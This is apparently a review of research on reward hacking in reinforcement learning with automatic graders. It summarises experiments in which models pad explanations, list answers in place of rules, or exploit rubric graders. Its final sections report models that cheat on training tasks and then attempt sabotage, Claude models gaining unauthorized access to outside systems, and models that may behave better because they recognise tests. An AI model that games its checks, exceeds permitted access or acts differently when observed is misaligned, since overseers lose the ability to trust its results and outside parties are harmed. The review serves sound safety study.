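A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it depends on the policy and the starting model but not on what is correct, so it penalizes good and bad changes alike. It can limit how much the share of accepted errors changes. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, for instance, the share can change by at most 10 percentage points, but 0.02 nats is a very small divergence for a training run.

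These limits apply to what monitoring can guarantee, but monitoring can still work. A person or model that reads the answers and understands the task has information that is missing from the verdicts. For example, someone who saw the policy copying an obviously wrong hint would recognize the problem.

Moya and colleagues add that information through audits, which check whether selected accepted answers are correct. Their method estimates which parameter changes make accepted errors more likely and adjusts the model in the opposite direction, after removing the part of the adjustment that would change the pass rate. The pass rate is the sum of correct answers and accepted errors, so if it stays the same while accepted errors fall, correct answers must rise by the same amount.

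The Qwen model reached 97.2% correctness on test prompts with audits of every accepted answer, and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter, which took an average of 72 audits per run. A simpler correction that did not protect the pass rate reached 98.4% and 96.1%, respectively. Protecting the pass rate made the model improve faster early in training but did not improve the final result.

The experiment shows that a modest amount of true feedback can reverse a severe Goodhart effect, at least in a small model with a known flaw. But this feedback brings back some of the cost that verifiers had removed. Suppose a run needs 15.2 million grades, half the answers pass, and people audit a quarter of the passing answers at $0.67 each. The audits would cost about $1.3 million, or four times the estimated cost of generating the answers. A large run might need to audit a much smaller fraction, but Moya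 and colleagues did not test one. The audits must also be accurate, and the proof that the method helps requires them to cover the errors the policy actually makes.

### Exact verifiers

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, the pass rate equals the share of answers that are correct, and training never rewards a wrong one. Optimization may still stall or overfit to the training prompts, but it cannot produce a Goodhart effect on what the verifier checks.

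Sudoku grids and formal proofs come close to this, because no amount of training makes an invalid proof valid. The remaining risk in the checking itself comes from software bugs or tampering.

Even an exact check applies only to the task as written. If a formal theorem's assumptions contradict each other, it still has valid proofs, but they don't establish what its author meant, so passing the check is an imperfect proxy. Training that rewards quick successes may also favor such theorems because they are easier to prove.

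The 2ε bound limits this damage when misstated tasks are rare. If 1% of the formal theorems are misstated and the checker is exact on the rest, the proxy and true scores on that set cannot differ by more than 1 percentage point. The bound covers only the tasks in that set, so it does not limit how a habit learned from the misstated theorems might affect the model's work elsewhere.

### The version that survives

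Harder optimization does not make every imperfect proxy fail. With independent normal errors, the true score keeps rising indefinitely, and with some flawed verifiers the gap between the proxy score and the true score narrows. But if a policy can produce answers that the grader consistently overrates, some ways of raising the grade lower the true score, and the grade provides no signal to avoid them. Harder optimization lowers the true score when those answers become more likely at the expense of good ones. Whether this happens depends on how common the overrated answers are at the start, how the grading errors relate to quality, and which behaviors the model's parameters link together.

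These conditions apply equally whether the grader is a person who prefers confident answers, a reward model that gives long answers higher scores, or a test suite that misses a case. Automatic grading changes the kinds of errors the grader makes and how long a developer can practically optimize against them. A pass-or-fail verifier prevents scores from growing without limit, and a proof checker can reject invalid proofs, but a test suite with a consistent gap makes errors that training can reinforce.

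## What experiments with automatic graders show

In theory, a flawed grader can ruin a training run or do no harm, depending on its errors. Researchers have recently tested this for verifiers, rubrics and language-model graders by training the same model on the same tasks with different graders. They use a separate score to track the true objective, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models.

### One task, eight graders

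*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that a program can grade exactly. A language model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The access-control program takes ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, and applies the first rule that fits them. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all and work out which features settled each decision.

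The exact grade combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of the features that mattered that the explanation cited:

grade = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Explanations lose a little credit for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. Suppose three features determined a decision. An explanation that cites only those three has a precision and recall of 1, so it scores 1. One that cites those three and five others has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

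The researchers weakened this grader in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 updates against each version. The table gives the true score on 96 held-out test cases. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Grader used in training | Flaw | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
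| Language model | A model identifies the cited features and can misread them | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Some related features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Each feature has a 5% chance of being misread | 0.821 |
| Outcome only | Reasons do not count, only the decision | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Irrelevant features cost nothing | 0.692 |
| Noise, 15% | Each feature has a 15% chance of being misread | 0.678, 0.648 |
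| Sufficiency | Irrelevant features cost nothing | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Noise, 30% | Each feature has a 30% chance of being misread | 0.641 |

The exact grade raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The sufficiency grade measured whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers that grade, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In the first run, the sufficiency grade reached 0.940 on the held-out cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became slightly shorter, so checking their length would not have revealed the problem.

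The grader with outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though its scores were far too low. It still ranked most explanations in the right order, and group-based training depends on how each answer compares with the others in its group. If three explanations deserve 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 but get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages are still +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The coarse grader also kept most rankings intact, although its second run ended slightly below the range the researchers had predicted for a harmless flaw.

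Before training began, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. It was 0.208 for the sufficiency grader, 0.030 for a coarse grader and 0.042 or less for the outdated rules they tested. For the outcome-only grader it was 0.504, no better than chance. That grader failed in a different way from the sufficiency grader. Almost every rollout gave the right decision and earned full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 updates.

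The direction of the error also mattered. An optimistic grader gives scores that are too high on average, and a pessimistic one gives scores that are too low. The researchers fitted this rule to their results:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of updates with a learning signal

Damage is how far a run falls short of the runs with the exact grade. β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a learning signal in 60% of updates, the rule gives damage of 0.22 for an optimistic grader and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. Optimistic errors can reward a bad habit that is easy for the model to learn, such as padding. Pessimistic errors mostly withhold reward from good answers, which wastes training without teaching the model worse behavior.

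These results suggest that a grader's reliability in training doesn't depend simply on whether it is a program or a learned model. The language-model grader did about as well as the exact one, while two fixed programs with no random errors left the model worse than it was at the start. However, the language-model grader was used in only one run, and the researchers had checked that its rankings were mostly right.

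A second set of experiments used different training software and two models. The sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none explained it. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size, and it covers only models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

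More capable models may exploit such a grader more. When the researchers first gave one model extra fine-tuning, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from the sufficiency grader rose from 0.017 to 0.087. The padding also carried over to real access-control rules that the model had not seen. Citing nearly everything scores well on those rules, so padding produced the highest combined score of any version, and that score did not reveal the problem.

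### Rubrics with a weak and a strong grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on open-ended medical and science questions, which have no exact grade. A language model graded the answers against rubrics. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. As a reference, the researchers used a panel of three leading models from different companies, whose grades did not affect training.

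The researchers measured exploitation as the share of new credit that all three panel members rejected. New credit was any credit an answer had gained on a criterion since the previous checkpoint, 25 updates earlier.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
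| New credit that the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score, medical | 0.293, at update 200 | 0.316, at the end |

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising to the end, while the panel's score leveled off partway through. In the medical run, HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, shows most clearly when the two diverged. The HealthBench score peaked at update 200, and by update 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with learned reward models. With the strong grader, the training score and the panel's score stayed close together.

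Larger policies did no better in the medical runs with the weak grader. At 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike, the share of new credit rejected started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In about a third of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another third, the grader gave credit for a claim that the answer never stated. In the rest, the answer touched on the right subject without making the required point.

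Using a stronger grader did not fix flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

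The rubrics probably contributed to this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good medical answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Training also made answers longer and added incorrect claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different rubrics would prevent this.

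The training score gave no warning, but they did find a warning sign that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. During a run, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other.

The panel's members could share errors with the graders, although the members agreed with medical and science experts about as much as those experts agreed with one another. Each combination of model and grader had only one training run, so the exact timing of the split could differ in another run.

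### Lists in place of rules

Training can also exploit graders that are not language models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the question and checks the labels, so it also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name without explaining the labels.

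A stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars before checking, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names fails. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, one with each verifier, for about 500 updates. In the copy trained with the usual verifier, the scores from both checks rose together until about update 250. The usual score then kept rising while the stricter score leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

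Both verifiers were fixed programs, so the gap came from the flaw in the check, not from automation. The strict score stopped rising but did not fall, so this Goodhart effect was milder than the one in the medical rubric run. Later training raised the score from the flawed check without improving the model's ability to find rules.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 of these tasks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models never used lists to pass. GPT-5 did so 4 times and the smaller GPT-5 nano 368 times. For GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Most of these cases were on the hardest tasks, which suggests that models fall back on lists when they cannot find the rule. But OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so we can't tell from the differences between them whether RLVR was the cause.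 The two OLMo runs are better evidence that it was.

### Random and systematic errors

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier's mistakes matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which RLVR tolerates wrongly accepted answers and any hacking comes from the starting model, and another in which training amplifies the hacking. Separating random errors from systematic ones resolves much of this disagreement.

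Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to tests for short Python programs. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts. That turns each advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability p, the average is:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With a 20% error rate, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its original strength. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with such errors scored within 1 percentage point of the clean result, 0.890, at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. At 40%, its score dropped substantially. The smaller differences were measured on 90 problems, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points at a 20% error rate.

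Errors that affected individual rollouts did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 without errors, although there were only two such runs. Arunkumar and colleagues found that 15% noise did much more harm in their task, where the noise applied to each of ten features, so about 80% of rollouts had at least one error.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied grading errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models on decimal sums, and clean grading raised the pass rate from about 20% to 90%. They then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start. Their accuracy rose but leveled off below the level reached with clean grading, because nearly every answer passed. When the word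 was "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

The effect of a few wrongly accepted answers at the start of training depends on what else the model does when it uses the rewarded phrase. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the true advantage of the starting model's answers that contained a given phrase. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, and phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually became rarer and did no harm.

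A verifier's error rate was a poor predictor of how well training would turn out. One verifier accepted any number close enough to the correct answer, and training leveled off. The researchers then narrowed it to accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but gave a worse final result, probably because it taught the model to err in that direction.

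Rejecting correct answers did less lasting damage. When one verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. In the plateau cases, using an exact verifier for one update in ten largely restored progress, but preventing a collapse required using it for one update in two.

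Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Several of the studies concern errors that researchers did not plant. Zhao and colleagues used a language-model grader that tended to accept generic opening phrases, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But Zhang found that weak tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems. The amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 updates, so even systematic errors can be harmless if the policy does not learn to produce them.

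The evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. This gap is serious because developers now spend heavily on such tasks.

### Longer training with different graders

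These experiments mostly vary the grader. Showing that more compute worsens Goodhart effects also requires evidence about longer training, and that evidence is mixed.

Two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. According to Helff and colleagues, they had the same training setup, except that OLMo 3.1 had more reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 never passed the train tasks with a list, and OLMo 3.1 did so 13 times in 1,000. That fits the claim that larger runs worsen Goodhart effects, but the number is small and comes from one pair of models. Arunkumar and colleagues found no measurable change when they doubled one model's training with the sufficiency grader to 300 updates.

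The medical rubric runs are more informative because they include results for both graders at several stages of training. Training past update 200 made the model worse on HealthBench with the weak grader and better with the strong one, so the effect of more compute depended on the grader.

Grades that come from the policy itself are a more extreme case. Some researchers avoid answer keys by rewarding the answer the model gives most often. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of these rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates, while the reward kept rising. On large training sets, every such method in that study collapsed by about 1,000 updates. In other studies, a small amount of outside checking, such as a proof in Lean, prevented most of the loss.

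The rule in *Rate or Fate?* also covers compute. A longer run can make up for some random verifier errors, but only if the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Because the rule assumes that errors are random, it would not have distinguished "Certainly" from "python".

None of these experiments varies compute and reward source separately across a full range of both. The rubric and train experiments follow two graders through a run, but every grader is automatic, and neither experiment includes human grades or a reward model that researchers regularly retrain. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes close. It varies the noise in the rewards, the use of self-generated rewards and the number of training problems (from 8 to 2,048), but it changes the data rather than the compute.

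*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2026) appears from its title to address the question more directly. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the study added random errors to the grading of school mathematics problems and found that rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, so this result does not test what happens when a policy can learn to trigger the grader's mistakes.

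### Costs that the grade leaves out

A verifier that grades every answer correctly can still encourage guessing. An answer matcher usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns an average reward of 0.05, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. If wrong answers scored −1 and "I don't know" scored 0, guessing would earn more on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

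In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and compared accuracy on the questions that every model in a group had answered. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

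| Model | Left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Same, after fine-tuning on R1's answers | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Same size, with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Same, after fine-tuning on R1's answers | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
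| Same size, with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

All the reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered. DeepSeek-R1 was also more accurate and better calibrated on the shared questions, but its accuracy on the questions it newly attempted was modest. Someone who relied on those answers would have seen more confident mistakes, even though the model was better overall.

The Qwen models complicate the explanation. Nearly all of their drop in unanswered questions appears with supervised fine-tuning, and the models with reinforcement learning differ little from the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning used answers from DeepSeek-R1, so the models may have copied a habit that R1 learned through reinforcement learning. The table is not enough to confirm this, because DeepSeek also used other methods to train R1. Tu and colleagues say that these drawbacks are not unique to RLVR.

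They also cite evidence that long reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions and more likely to reveal private information. An answer matcher would not detect either change. Some reported gains may also be smaller than they look, because researchers often allow a trained model more attempts than the model they compare it with. When Tu and colleagues tested published models under uniform conditions, two of the models had 2024 AIME scores that differed from the published figures by 6 and 8 points.

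### Flawed environments in frontier training

Laboratory experiments use small models and flaws that researchers chose. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used the company's own programming environments. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other situations, for example by cooperating with malicious requests and attempting sabotage. *Wrong the Same Way* cites the work as evidence that reward hacking in production training can generalize into broader misalignment.

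Making flawed tasks rare may therefore not be enough to limit the harm. But because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the experiment shows what can follow once a model learns to hack, not how often hacking arises without that help or how its frequency changes with compute.

In December 2026, Kaplan raised a related concern about Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not pass each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that developers under a limit on pretraining alone would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and warned, "That may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*.

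The reason, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Even a low rate of flaws would affect many environments at that scale. If 1% of 5,000 environments had a flaw, a model could exploit 50 of them.

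This is an important admission from a developer with access to its own training records. It supports the idea that flawed grading causes problems in the largest models as well as in small experiments. It is weaker evidence about the effect of compute, because the report gives no figures for how much reinforcement learning the affected models received or whether models that received more behaved worse. Kaplan was also arguing against a rival's proposal.

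The 凤凰网 report does not name the incidents. Anthropic disclosed several in 2026, some of which involved flaws in test environments rather than training environments. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. That mistake doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the models to act this way.

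In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, and some of its actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

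Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Training that rewards only task success could plausibly encourage the second, but establishing that would require comparing them with models trained in repaired environments.

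### Why falling hacking rates are hard to interpret

Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers also repair their graders between model generations, which can by itself lower the rate of reward hacking. So even if such reports showed less reward hacking in each generation while training budgets grew, that would not necessarily contradict the claim that more compute makes it worse.

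Suppose that 10% of the tasks in a test have an exploitable flaw and that a model exploits 20% of those, so its overall hacking rate is 2%. The developer then repairs most of the flawed tasks, leaving flaws in 2% of the test, and trains the next model for longer. If the new model exploits 60% of the remaining flaws, its overall rate is 1.2%. The published rate has fallen by 40%, although the new model is three times as likely to exploit a flaw when there is one.

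Repairing graders can have an effect this large. Gupta and Joshi report that improving the graders for a set of agent tasks cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how often the agents completed the tasks. To find out whether the models themselves had changed, a developer would need to test the old and new models on the same flawed tasks and keep those tasks out of training.

Even that comparison could mislead if newer models are better at recognizing tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reason may be better training, or it may be that newer models can tell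 they are being tested.
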